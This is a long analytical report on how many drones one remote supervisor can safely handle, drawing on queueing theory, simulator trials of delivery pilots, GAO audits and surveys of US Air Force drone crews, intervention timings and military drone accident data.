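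The model assumes that tasks arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. One person handles the tasks one at a time, the queue can grow without limit, and the results describe the long-run average. Saephan and Sadler (2025) apply the model in a NASA study, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, and call these assumptions restrictive. They add that other researchers have found such simple models to work as well as more sophisticated ones.

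The unlimited queue fits small fleets poorly, because the number of drones waiting can't exceed the number in the fleet. A standard variant of the model accounts for this limit. For the six drones in the fan-out example, it gives an average wait of about 2.8 minutes and a utilisation of 81%. For four drones, it gives about 1.3 minutes and 60%.

On this calculation, one person can supervise six drones if each can safely wait nearly three minutes whenever it needs help. A drone can usually wait that long if it is hovering over an empty field until someone approves its new route, but not if it is on course to hit a helicopter or about to run out of battery. So the safe number depends as much on what the aircraft do while they wait as on how busy the supervisor is.

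### Where the 70% limit comes from

*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the 70% limit to two main studies. In 1978, Schmidt used a queueing model and simulations to study air traffic control, and found that the average delay rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were above 70% busy. Cummings and others found the same effect in 2010 in people who worked with planning software to control several drones.

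Schmidt's result is weaker support for a threshold than it looks. In the basic queueing formula, the wait rises steeply but smoothly, from 1.9 times the average task length at 65% utilisation to three times at 75%, with no sudden change at 70%. A 70% limit is therefore a choice about how much delay to accept, and a task that can't wait might need a much lower limit. The missile study is better evidence because it measured how well operators performed, although redirecting missiles is quite unlike watching parcel drones.

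In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students' error rate rose in a straight line with utilisation, the share of time they were busy, from about 28% at one-third utilisation to 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%, with no sudden jump at 70%. But the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of the last break, so the students with the highest utilisation had also gone longest without a rest. The students had only five minutes of practice, and their error rates would be disastrous in a control room.

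*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) tested the relationship on a larger group, with 74 participants supervising simulated fleets of mixed vehicles. Higher utilisation went with longer waits caused by poorly directed attention. Adding this relationship to a computer model of the operation made the model's predictions for other fleet designs more accurate. Busy people therefore seem to take longer to turn to the vehicle that needs them, in addition to the time it spends in a queue. This supports keeping utilisation moderate, but it does not show that the limit should be 70%.

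Saephan and Sadler doubt that the established range applies to people supervising many highly automated aircraft, and suggest that the best range may differ by application. The 70% figure is probably best used for planning. A company that expects its supervisors to be busy 90% of the time should also expect long delays. Even an expected 60% doesn't guarantee safety, because an hourly average doesn't show how busy supervisors are in the worst five minutes.

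### Recent studies of pilots with many aircraft

The Saephan and Sadler study shows how much of a supervisor's time one task, radio calls to controllers, can take. It uses recordings from a 2022 simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each managed 4 or 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls, which averaged about 14 seconds each. The researchers used those timings to run 1,000 half-hour simulations for each fleet size.

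| Aircraft | Share of the pilot's time spent on radio calls | Average wait before a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

If one accepts the 70% figure, the table suggests a limit of ten aircraft. That would be a best case, because the calculation leaves out every duty except radio calls and allows no time to switch between aircraft. In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the pilot would have been on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a pause. The pilots in the original experiment rated their workload with twelve aircraft near the top of the scale, and they often used the wrong call sign or frequency even with four aircraft.

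Replacing speech with data messages didn't significantly reduce the pilots' workload in that experiment. Data messages alone may not be enough to let one pilot handle many aircraft in controlled airspace, because someone still has to keep track of which aircraft needs which clearance.

Research presented to the NASA-convened working group in 2025 also found that communication requirements mattered more for workload and performance than the number of aircraft "in this particular set of operations", according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*. Companies planning passenger flights under air traffic control have tested far fewer aircraft per supervisor than delivery companies use. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which each supervisor from Wisk, an air taxi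 developer, oversaw three aircraft on instrument routes and spoke to controllers directly.

Delivery pilots have far less to do for each aircraft. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested Wing's pilots on a simulator of its delivery system around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot completed two hour-long trials, one with about 30 drones in the air and one with about 76. The drones took orders and made deliveries by themselves. The pilots watched for manned aircraft and bad weather, and could pause the service to keep more drones from taking off.

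The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more means overload. For the six pilots whose results they kept, workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly with the number of drones. The team also built a computer model of the trials, using the average number of drones in the air in each. It predicted overload in every condition, with average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. The model overestimated workload even though it assumed that each extra drone would add less work than the one before.

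Eye tracking helps explain the result. The pilots spent 71% of their time looking at the four displays on the one that showed manned aircraft, and 24% on the one that showed Wing's drones. Their job was mostly to watch an area of sky, which stays the same size whether 30 or 76 drones are flying in it.

A cautious reading of the results from Adams and colleagues is that in a highly automated delivery service, the number of drones is a poor measure of how hard the pilot is working. Adams and colleagues go further, concluding that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. Six pilots are too few to establish that, because a test this small can easily miss a moderate difference. Every pilot also did the 76-drone trial second, after an hour's practice, so what they had learned could have hidden any harm from the extra drones. Wing, which helped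 to design the evaluation, has a commercial interest in high ratios of drones to pilots. The team plans a second phase that varies other things, such as the size and geography of the area.

Other research shows that the number varies widely with the task. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites a 2023 study, also with Adams as first author, of military field trials. One person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds in those trials, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. At the low end, Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could successfully supervise four aircraft "even in complex situations".

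In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mix watching vehicles with intervening in them. They tested only watching, with 24 people monitoring between three and nine simulated self-driving road vehicles in a suburb. Coventry University, where Birrell works, gives the result as five vehicles. This is far fewer than the 76 drones, although people mainly watched in both studies. Those watching the road vehicles had to monitor each one's surroundings on streets full of pedestrians and parked cars, whereas Wing's pilots could check for threats to the whole fleet on one map.

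In light of these studies, the older fan-out results seem to apply to a narrower problem. In most of the early experiments, people supervised vehicles that regularly needed individual decisions, such as where to go next or whether to fire. Four to six vehicles is a believable limit under those conditions. If the software makes almost all of those decisions, the supervisor's work comes from radio calls, nearby traffic and unusual events, and capping the number of aircraft may be a poor way to limit that work. Two supervisors with twenty drones each can have very different workloads if one watches a quiet rural area and the other watches the approaches to a busy heliport.

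### Decision aids and shared fleets

Better software can reduce the work of supervising drones, but it can also add to it. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, one decision aid used a timeline to highlight busy periods ahead and recommended ways to spread out the tasks. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the harder session, their drones waited in queues longer than those of people who had the same timeline without the recommendations. The researchers concluded that users of this aid were not effectively controlling even four drones.

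*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a more successful aid, software that learned from a few demonstrations how people ran a simulated search and rescue mission and then advised new participants. It significantly improved team performance and, if anything, slightly reduced mental load. Participants also believed it would let them manage more drones, though that is only their impression. The software may have done better because it imitated choices people make during a mission, while the older aid drew attention away from the present to problems that might never happen. Designers are also experimenting with displays, such as the mixed-reality sandtable for drone fleets in *FleetScape* (2026).

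Companies can also shorten waits without hiring anyone by having supervisors share work. Suppose two supervisors handle two-minute tasks and are each busy 70% of the time. With separate fleets, the average wait is 4 minutes 40 seconds. If both take the next task from a common list, the equivalent formula for two people gives an average wait of just under two minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has tasks waiting.

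Sharing works only if supervisors can switch quickly between aircraft. A supervisor who takes over an unfamiliar drone has to find out where it is, what it is carrying and what has already gone wrong. If this adds 30 seconds to every task, the two supervisors are busy 87.5% of the time, and the average wait rises to about eight minutes, longer than with separate fleets. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025), a desktop simulation study, examined the burden of coordination separately. According to DRONELIFE, part of the NASA-convened group is now working on how remote crews should divide tasks and hand aircraft over.

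### When every aircraft needs help at once

The basic queueing model assumes that one drone's problem doesn't make another's more likely, which is false during a thunderstorm or a mobile network failure. Suppose a storm forces a supervisor to choose a new landing place for each of twenty drones, at 30 seconds a drone. The last drone waits nine and a half minutes. If nothing else happens in that hour, the supervisor's utilisation is only 17%, which would look comfortable in a report of average workload.

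Saephan and Sadler found a milder version of this in their radio simulations. For a given number of aircraft, the runs with the lowest utilisation often had the longest queues, because the calls came in bunches with quiet periods between them. A company that reviews only hourly averages could therefore fail to notice its most dangerous hours because they look the easiest.

The best defence is a command that works on the whole fleet. Someone still has to notice when the weather turns, but Wing's pilots can then stop all further take-offs with a single action instead of dealing with 76 drones one by one. This is probably a large part of why extra drones added so little to their work.

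Adams and colleagues tested that by changing the weather report near the end of each trial. In the trials with about 30 drones, the new report showed the wind rising from 12 to 22 knots (22 to 41 kilometres per hour), and the pilots were supposed to pause the service. Four of the six had not paused it two minutes later. Three of those four still gave the wrong answer to a question about the service more than five minutes after the change. Most of the pilots knew roughly when a new report was due. The pilots did better in the 76-drone trial, which the researchers attributed to practice.

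The display was partly responsible. It showed the wind speed as a few characters in a line of coded text, on a slide that replaced the weather tools the pilots normally use. An alarm would presumably have helped. Still, most of the pilots missed the one event that affected every drone, even though their workload was normal and they answered more than 92% of the questions about the situation correctly. A supervisor with plenty of spare capacity can still miss a warning, and that matters more when the warning applies to 76 aircraft instead of one.

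The test also left out the harder part of the emergency, which is handling drones already flying in the wind. Pausing the service only stops drones on the ground from taking off. Wing's pilots can order a drone to land immediately, though they rarely do. The researchers excluded that command so they could study monitoring and first reactions separately. If dozens of drones had needed safe landing places at the same time, fleet size might have mattered a great deal.

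In a network failure, even a fleet-wide command may not get through. The supervisor may see every drone's position freeze on the map and be unable to respond. Adding supervisors wouldn't help until the link came back, so the drones have to carry out stored procedures by themselves, as the FAA's waivers require. *GURU* describes a more ambitious version of this autonomy from CODE, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable.

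Once the network returns, all the drones may need the supervisor's attention at once, with some flying home, some holding and some on the ground in places nobody has checked. If each needs a minute, a supervisor with 50 drones needs 50 minutes to get through them. A company could keep extra staff on call, or program the drones to stay safely where they are until someone gets to them. Before approving a ratio, a regulator could ask for a test of this situation with the full fleet in the air, and measure how long the last drone waits.

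## Whether operators in service are overloaded

Experiments show how people cope with a set of aircraft for about an hour. Professional drone operators also work nights, fill in forms and cover for absent colleagues, so they can be overloaded in two ways. They may have too many tasks at once, which is the problem that fan-out and queueing theory describe, or they may work too many hours, usually because their employer has too few crews.

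A pilot who watches one surveillance aircraft circle a village for ten hours overnight may be busy for only a fifth of that time, far below the 70% limit that many researchers use, and still be exhausted by dawn. A delivery pilot who has slept well may have nothing to do for three hours until a storm sets off fifteen alerts in a minute. The surveillance pilot needs more colleagues to share the night shifts. An extra day off wouldn't help the delivery pilot, who needs fewer aircraft to supervise or better software.

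Most of the detailed evidence from operators in service concerns hours and staffing. It comes from US Air Force crews of the Predator, which the service retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras, fly each aircraft by satellite from a base in the United States. For most of both aircraft's history, a separate crew near the runway overseas has handled take-off and landing.

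### Too few crews for the patrols

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, has examined these crews several times. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) found that units had between 7 and 8.5 crews for each round-the-clock patrol, and at times only six, while the Air Force's standard was ten.

The Air Force's standard of ten crews may itself have been too low. It was based on a 2008 study that left out launching and landing the aircraft, safety evaluations and some office work. The study recommended nine crews, so keeping ten gave a small margin, but headquarters officials told GAO that the number should probably increase.

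A patrol takes 168 hours of flying a week. Split equally, that is about 17 hours per crew with ten crews, 24 with seven and 28 with six. These figures are minimums because they exclude leave, illness and the overlap when one aircraft relieves another. But 28 hours is well short of a full working week, so much of the strain must have come from the rest of the job. In Air Force surveys that GAO cites, more than 57% of respondents said they worked over 50 hours a week. Pilots in seven of GAO's ten discussion groups said they had briefings and office duties on top of their flying shifts.

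The Air Force tried to refuse some requests for patrols because it had too few crews. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between commanders and the services, overrode some of the refusals. Training suffered as a result. In fiscal year 2013, one unit flew about 19,600 hours in combat and only 940 in training.

GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found large gaps again, this time by comparing the number of people with the number of posts that Congress had funded:

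| Date and role | Funded posts | People in them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015, pilots | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| September 2019, pilots | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| September 2019, sensor operators | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The number of pilots grew by 45% in those four years, but the gap hardly changed because the number of posts grew almost as fast. The Air Force added posts partly to create a new wing, so that units could take turns away from combat. The 2019 shortfall is therefore measured against a more generous plan, and it doesn't show that each pilot was working as hard as in 2015.

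These shortages are slow to fix because experienced crews also have to teach new ones. At the main Reaper training school, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, the Air Force had filled 75% of the pilot instructor posts and 58% of the sensor operator instructor posts by September 2019. It had based the number of posts on a course lasting 49 days, but the course now took 83. The school suspended about 15% of the training to cope. A training official described a cycle in which people leave, fewer remain to fly and teach, the remaining instructors work harder, and some of them leave too.

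Retention figures are less bleak. The Air Force tries to keep 60 to 65% of pilots when their first commitment ends, and it uses the share who accept a bonus for staying as a rough guide. In the 2019 fiscal year, 75% of drone pilots who had previously flown manned aircraft accepted, compared with 53% of those who had flown only drones. Among sensor operators finishing their first term, 42% re-enlisted in 2017 and 64% in the first part of 2019, after the Air Force raised their pay. Contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year, so some of those who left may have wanted better pay for similar work. Leaders at one base told GAO that crews joined the Air National Guard or left the service to get a break from constant combat.

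### What the auditors asked for and what they got

GAO made recommendations in four reports. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) also covered the Army, and GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) dealt with promotions and office posts rather than workload. These are the recommendations that concerned the Air Force's staffing and working conditions:

| Year | GAO's request | What the Air Force did |
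|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Update the number of crews per patrol | Issued a new standard in April 2017 |
| 2014 | Set a minimum number of crews | Set it at ten per patrol in November 2015 |
| 2014 | Develop a recruiting and retention strategy | Drew up over 140 initiatives and cut the number of patrols |
| 2014 | Consider enlisted or civilian pilots | Trained enlisted pilots for the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft |
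| 2014 | Use feedback from pilots | Collected nearly 2,500 comments from drone units |
| 2014 | Study the effects of fighting a war from home | Adopted a policy of regular time away from combat in January 2017 |
| 2014 | Analyse how flying drones affects promotion | Did not do so |
| 2017 | Address temporary pilots, low cadet interest and workload | Ended temporary postings, but gave no evidence on workload |
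| 2017 | Check whether staffing goals serve wider goals | Tracked filled posts, which reached 115% for pilots in May 2024 |
| 2017 | Explore other ways to add pilots | Used enlisted pilots and larger bonuses |
| 2019 | Review how it manages office posts for aviators | Introduced a new system in 2020 |
| 2020 | Track progress towards enough crews for time away from combat | Did not do so before GAO dropped the request as no longer valid |
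| 2020 | Update the number of instructors needed | Updated it in December 2023, with annual revisions since |

GAO counts eleven of these thirteen as implemented, but that is limited evidence about the crews' workload. When GAO closed the 2017 request that mentioned workload, the Air Force had shown only that drone pilots accepted retention bonuses at a higher rate than other pilots. That is a poor measure of fatigue because airlines recruit pilots with experience in manned aircraft, which gives those pilots more reason to turn down a bonus, however tired the drone pilots are.

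The Air Force also defined completion loosely, counting an initiative as complete once the office tracking it had handed it to somebody else. In June 2019 it described its 140 initiatives as "an almost 90 percent solution" and closed that office. One initiative was to change crews' shifts only every four to six months, but squadrons at the bases GAO visited still changed them every five to eight weeks. Another, which the Air Force had marked as complete, was to create a Reaper wing that didn't yet exist.

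The Army had nearly the opposite problem, with many of its crews flying too little in training. In the 2015 fiscal year, 61 of its 73 drone units flew less than half of their annual minimum of 340 training hours. The Army gathered more feedback from its operators, as GAO had asked, but did not test whether its entrance exam predicted who would do well. GAO's request for a better training strategy was still open in July 2024.

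### How exhausted the crews were

The Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed Predator and Reaper crews several times, in work led largely by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle. *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) compared full-time active-duty crews with National Guard and Reserve crews who flew the same aircraft. It used a standard questionnaire on emotional exhaustion, cynicism about work and confidence in doing it well.

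*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compared surveys from 2010 and 2012. Its measure of distress had 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and daily roles over the past week. Scores could range from 0 to 180, and 63 or more counted as high. A second questionnaire covered symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as nightmares and flashbacks after a traumatic event.

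| Survey | Sample | Share with high scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 survey, in Chappelle and colleagues | 670 crew members, a response rate of about 39% | About 20% for distress, 5% for PTSD symptoms | 2% for PTSD symptoms among noncombatant airmen at the same base |
| Ouma and colleagues | 426 crew members | 26% for exhaustion and 16% for cynicism on active duty | 14% and 7% in the Guard and Reserve |
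| 2012 survey, in Chappelle and colleagues | 1,094 crew members, a response rate of about 49% | 10.7% for distress, 1.6% for PTSD symptoms | 12 to 17% for PTSD symptoms among soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots described high operational stress in another survey by the school, which covered more than 800 people between 2009 and 2011. This doesn't contradict the lower figures, since a person can find a job very stressful without reaching a clinical threshold for distress. The surveys from around 2010 came from the same school and the same small workforce, so they probably share many respondents and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

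In both surveys that Chappelle and colleagues compared, fewer than half of the crews responded. The results could be too low if the most exhausted people didn't find time to reply, or too high if people with grievances were more likely to. Apart from the PTSD comparisons, the surveys mostly lack a suitable comparison group, such as fighter pilots or air traffic controllers on similar shifts. When a pilot in one of GAO's discussion groups complained about long hours, another replied that every squadron in the Air Force worked long hours.

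Together, the surveys show that a substantial minority of crews were in serious difficulty, but the majority were coping. Most crews also liked the work. In 12 of the 14 discussion groups that GAO held for its 2020 report, crews described their daily effect on operations as something good about the job.

### Whether human control was to blame

Air Force crews mostly blamed their exhaustion on things other than the need for a human pilot on each aircraft, so their experience is a weaker argument for more automation. In the 2012 survey by Chappelle and colleagues, they named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main problems. Two years earlier they had also named the difficulty of returning to family life after a day at war, badly designed workstations, and the effort of watching and listening to continuous streams of data.

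The comparison by Ouma and colleagues helps separate these causes. Active-duty crews were about twice as likely as Guard and Reserve crews to be highly exhausted, even though both flew the same aircraft under the same kind of human control. Almost the same share of each group, 53% and 52%, attributed a moderate or large amount of their stress to shift work, so shift work alone doesn't explain the difference. Active-duty crews were more likely to report longer hours, remote postings and worries about their careers, any of which might explain it.

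Shift work still harmed crews. Pilots on the midnight shift had to choose each weekend between sleeping by day and seeing their families, and one told GAO, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids." Specialists at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada said crews would adjust better if they kept the same shift for three or four months. Shift schedules can cause this problem at any level of automation that still requires someone to work at night.

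But the two surveys that Chappelle and colleagues compared suggest that shifts and hours do not fully explain distress. Between 2010 and 2012, the share of respondents on evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%, and the share who worked more than 50 hours a week rose from 35% to 39%, yet high distress fell by about half. The 2012 respondents were more often new to their posts, with 58% having served two years or less, up from 36%, and distress may take time to build up. They also answered online, whereas the earlier survey was handed out on paper. Either difference could hide a harmful effect of night work. The surveys are much better evidence of what crews complained about than of what caused their distress.

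The content of the missions also mattered, though probably less than is commonly assumed. In 13 of 14 discussion groups, people told GAO that witnessing or causing violence had harmed them psychologically. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of the research, reports preliminary evidence of more burnout and moral distress among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. But in the survey that Air & Space Forces Magazine described, 48% of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, reported high stress, compared with 41% of those on the Predator and Reaper.

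The Global Hawk flies its planned route by itself, and its pilots direct it with a keyboard and mouse, so it is closer than the Predator to the supervised drones that delivery companies use. If hand flying had been the main source of strain, Global Hawk crews should have been noticeably better off. The comparison is rough because the figures are for sensor operators rather than pilots, but it gives no sign that supervising a more automated aircraft protected people from the effects of a bad roster.

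Human control still played a part in the shortage. Because each aircraft had its own crew, every extra patrol required ten more crews under the Air Force's standard, and the number of patrols rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015. If one pilot could have safely watched two aircraft while they cruised, the Air Force would have needed fewer pilots for the same patrols, but just as many video analysts. Instead, each patrol needed many people, and the Air Force took on more patrols than it could staff. With enough crews, it could have kept the rule of one crew per aircraft without 50-hour weeks.

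Part of the strain came from the task itself. Human supervision requires someone to watch a screen for hours in case something happens, which is tiring. Crews in the 2010 survey listed this monitoring behind hours, staffing and shifts. It is the complaint most likely to remain in a well-staffed operation, and greater automation could make it worse by leaving the supervisor with less to do between alerts.

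### Military crews since 2024

The Air Force has had more drone pilots than posts since 2022. It told GAO that it could give crews time away from combat because it needed fewer of them and more were staying. The Air Force fixed the shortage while keeping two-person crews, which supports the view that demand for patrols had been a large part of the problem.

GAO's records are inconsistent about how far the Air Force had carried out its policy of giving crews time away from combat. According to the page on the 2020 report, the policy was in effect by June 2024. According to the page on the 2017 report, Air Force Special Operations Command began giving units a year away for every six months of operations in April 2024, but Air Combat Command planned to start only in October 2025, with six months away for every six on. The policy may have formally covered the whole force while only special operations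 crews were benefiting from it.

Automation has also begun to free crews for other work. O'Shea (2026), in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, describes a squadron at Creech that used to teach crews to take off and land the Reaper by hand. The aircraft can now do both automatically, and in October 2025 the squadron flew in combat for the first time. The extra squadron could give crews more rest if the Air Force spreads the existing patrols over more crews, but the Air Force could instead use it to fly more patrols.

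Events in 2026 make the second outcome easier to imagine. *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that combat losses have made the Air Force want a cheaper, more expendable replacement sooner. Losing aircraft doesn't by itself overload their crews, but the figures showing comfortable staffing date from before the war, and there appears to be no public survey of how Reaper crews have fared during it.

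### What this means for civil pilots

No public survey of delivery pilots, police drone crews or remote operations centres appears to match the Air Force's, which gave figures for hours, sleep and exhaustion from hundreds of people. The best workload evidence from a delivery company, the trials of Wing's pilots by Adams and colleagues, came from hour-long simulator sessions. The trials can show whether 76 drones are too many for an hour, but not how a pilot is faring at the end of a sixth consecutive shift. UPS isn't required to share any records it keeps of multi-aircraft flying with anyone but the FAA. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether civil pilots are coping well.

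The military record is not enough to determine how many aircraft a civil pilot should supervise. Two people operate one Reaper, while one delivery pilot may supervise twenty or more aircraft, so exhaustion among Reaper crews is not evidence that delivery pilots have too many tasks at once. It is also not a good argument for removing pilots, because most of the crews' complaints were about rosters, staffing and extra duties.

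Combat is the most obvious difference between military and civilian operators. Parcel delivery operators are spared the strain it causes, but police operators may not be, because their drones sometimes arrive at a shooting or a car crash before any officer does. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes exhaustion and helplessness among military operators who watch people suffer but cannot intervene. A police drone pilot could plausibly experience something similar, although they would see less suffering and help would usually be on its way.

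Civil companies can also refuse work more easily than the Air Force could. A delivery company that is short of pilots on a Friday evening can stop taking orders, though this costs it money and annoys customers. The Air Force sometimes failed when it tried to refuse commanders whose troops might die without air support. Commercial pressure is weaker but steady, and a manager who closes the service too often may be fired.

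The lessons about rosters carry over best because they don't depend on what the aircraft is doing. In the 2012 survey, 39% of the crews worked more than the 50 hours a week that the proposed Part 108 would allow. But the proposed limits would still let a company move someone from day shifts to night shifts and back within two weeks. Companies could give some night flights to pilots in a time zone where it is daytime, if regulators in both countries accepted the arrangement. This would be harder for a police force.

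Fatigue rules also depend on people admitting that they are tired. Air Force crews must report interrupted rest and may not fly until they have made up the lost time. Health staff at one base told GAO that crews often misreported how much they had rested, and members of one discussion group agreed. The crews didn't want to be grounded and leave their colleagues with extra work. A delivery pilot on hourly pay would have the same reason to keep quiet, and might lose a day's wages as well.

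High ratios of aircraft to pilots could make that pressure worse, even if each pilot's tasks are manageable. In the earlier Zipline illustration, the company needed about 131 people if each pilot supervised one aircraft, but only about nine, to keep two seats filled, if each supervised twenty. If two of the 131 resigned, the others would each work about half an hour more a week. If two of the nine resigned, the remaining seven would each have to work 48 hours a week, even if nobody took leave or fell ill. One more resignation would raise that to 56 hours, over the proposed limit. A small team can therefore go from comfortable to overworked in a month, and one person's absence can ground twenty aircraft instead of one.

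A company with such a team could protect itself by employing a few more people than the calculated minimum, at little cost per delivery. Regulators could ask for the extra staff when they approve a ratio. They could also ask for the shift pattern, the hours each supervisor actually worked and the time each took to respond to alerts late in a shift. If those records were published without identifying individuals, they would show whether civil pilots have too many tasks, too many hours or neither.

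## Whether a person able to intervene makes flights safer

Rules that require human control rely on a person to notice a problem, understand it and act before the aircraft hits something. Some problems leave plenty of time. If a drone's battery is weakening, its supervisor may have five minutes to choose a landing place. The supervisor has much less time to complete several steps when a drone is flying towards a light aeroplane.

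### How long an intervention takes

Suppose a delivery drone flying at 25 metres per second and a light aeroplane flying at 50 are heading straight towards each other, so the gap closes by 75 metres every second. The drone can pass narrowly under the aeroplane by descending 30 metres, which takes six seconds at 5 metres per second once someone has ordered the descent.

The FAA's advice to pilots on avoiding collisions gives a time for each step from first seeing the other aircraft until the pilot's own aircraft responds. For a pilot on board, the steps add up to 12.5 seconds. A remote supervisor has to go through the same steps and also wait for the control link twice, once to receive the warning and once to send the command.

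| Step | Pilot on board (FAA figures) | Attentive supervisor | Distracted supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the control station | – | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Notice and recognise the other aircraft | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 20.0 s |
| Realise that the two will collide | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Choose a response | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Enter the command | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Command reaches the aircraft | – | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
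| Aircraft starts to respond | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Aircraft descends 30 metres | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Total | 18.5 s | 22.1 s | 46.0 s |
| Distance needed at 75 metres per second | 1.4 km | 1.7 km | 3.5 km |

The seven seconds for entering a command come from a real aircraft, while the link delays and the distracted supervisor's 20 seconds are assumptions. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the FAA, reports that Predator pilots needed about seven seconds to switch off the autopilot. They had to go through four menus, and the flight controls had no effect until they finished.

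The link takes up only two of the attentive supervisor's 22 seconds, while noticing the problem takes 20 of the distracted supervisor's 46, so for simple commands such as "descend", a better alarm would probably save more time than a faster link. A drone that reacts automatically saves even more time. If its sensors and computer need one second, it can complete the same manoeuvre in nine seconds, travelling 675 metres.

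### Slow links and lost links

The half-second delay in the earlier example of manual flying is realistic for a satellite link. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and the video and the pilot's commands each make that trip. Compressing the video adds further delay. The delay is one reason crews near the runway landed Predators and Reapers over a direct radio link.

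When the link fails altogether, the drone follows its stored procedure, such as holding its position and then flying home, or landing where it is. If that procedure starts only after 30 seconds without a signal, the drone flying towards the aeroplane first covers 750 metres on its old course. A much shorter limit would send drones home after every brief interruption.

Stored procedures can fail too. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from returning to base as planned. It flew on into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators switched to another control station, restored the link and ordered the aircraft home. They succeeded because nothing was in the aircraft's path while they worked.

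A failed link can also leave a dangerous command pending. Williams describes an Army Shadow drone that was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. Its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's broken antenna never received it. The same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The software had still received no reply to the stop command, and sent that command to the second aircraft, which crashed. The crew had skipped items on the checklist, but their display also did not clearly show that the command was still active.

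### What the accident counts show

Williams sorted accidents involving five types of military drone by cause. The "human factors" category covers mistakes by the crew and also displays or alarms that misled them. The "aircraft" category covers mechanical and electrical failures. An accident could belong to both.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure | Usual landing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
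| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) | By hand, from beside the runway |
| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 (25%) from the landing system | Automatic |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) | By hand, from beside the runway or ship's net |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) | By hand, using an on-board camera |
| Global Hawk | 3 | 1 | 1 | Automatic |

Landing errors featured in 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68. A pilot landing the aircraft by hand from beside the runway has to reverse left and right when it flies towards them. The Shadow's designers eliminated errors by pilots beside the runway by giving the aircraft a launcher and an automatic landing system. However, the landing system contributed to a quarter of the Shadow's accidents. Williams gives no accident rates per landing, so the figures can't show which method was safer.

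Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) found a higher overall figure, with human causes in 60% of 221 American military drone accidents over ten years. Their method traces an accident back from the operator's mistake to the conditions, supervision and organisation behind it, so a badly designed menu or a missing procedure can count as a human cause. The 60% may therefore include accidents that would have happened even with nobody at the controls.

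Williams's review has no separate category for lost links. A 2003 Defense Department reliability study, which the review cites on other points, attributed a little over a tenth of drone failures to communications and more than a third to engines and propulsion. Even the communications figure is hard to interpret, because if a drone loses its link and then flies its stored route into a hill, an investigator could reasonably blame the radio, the route or the person who planned it.

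More recent figures are also mixed. Richardson and colleagues, who studied human mistakes in drone accidents from 2008 to 2019, report that technical failure is the largest cause of accidents overall. They expect the human share to grow as the technology improves, as it did in manned aviation. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years. The Army was also flying the Shadow less, so crews may have been short of practice.

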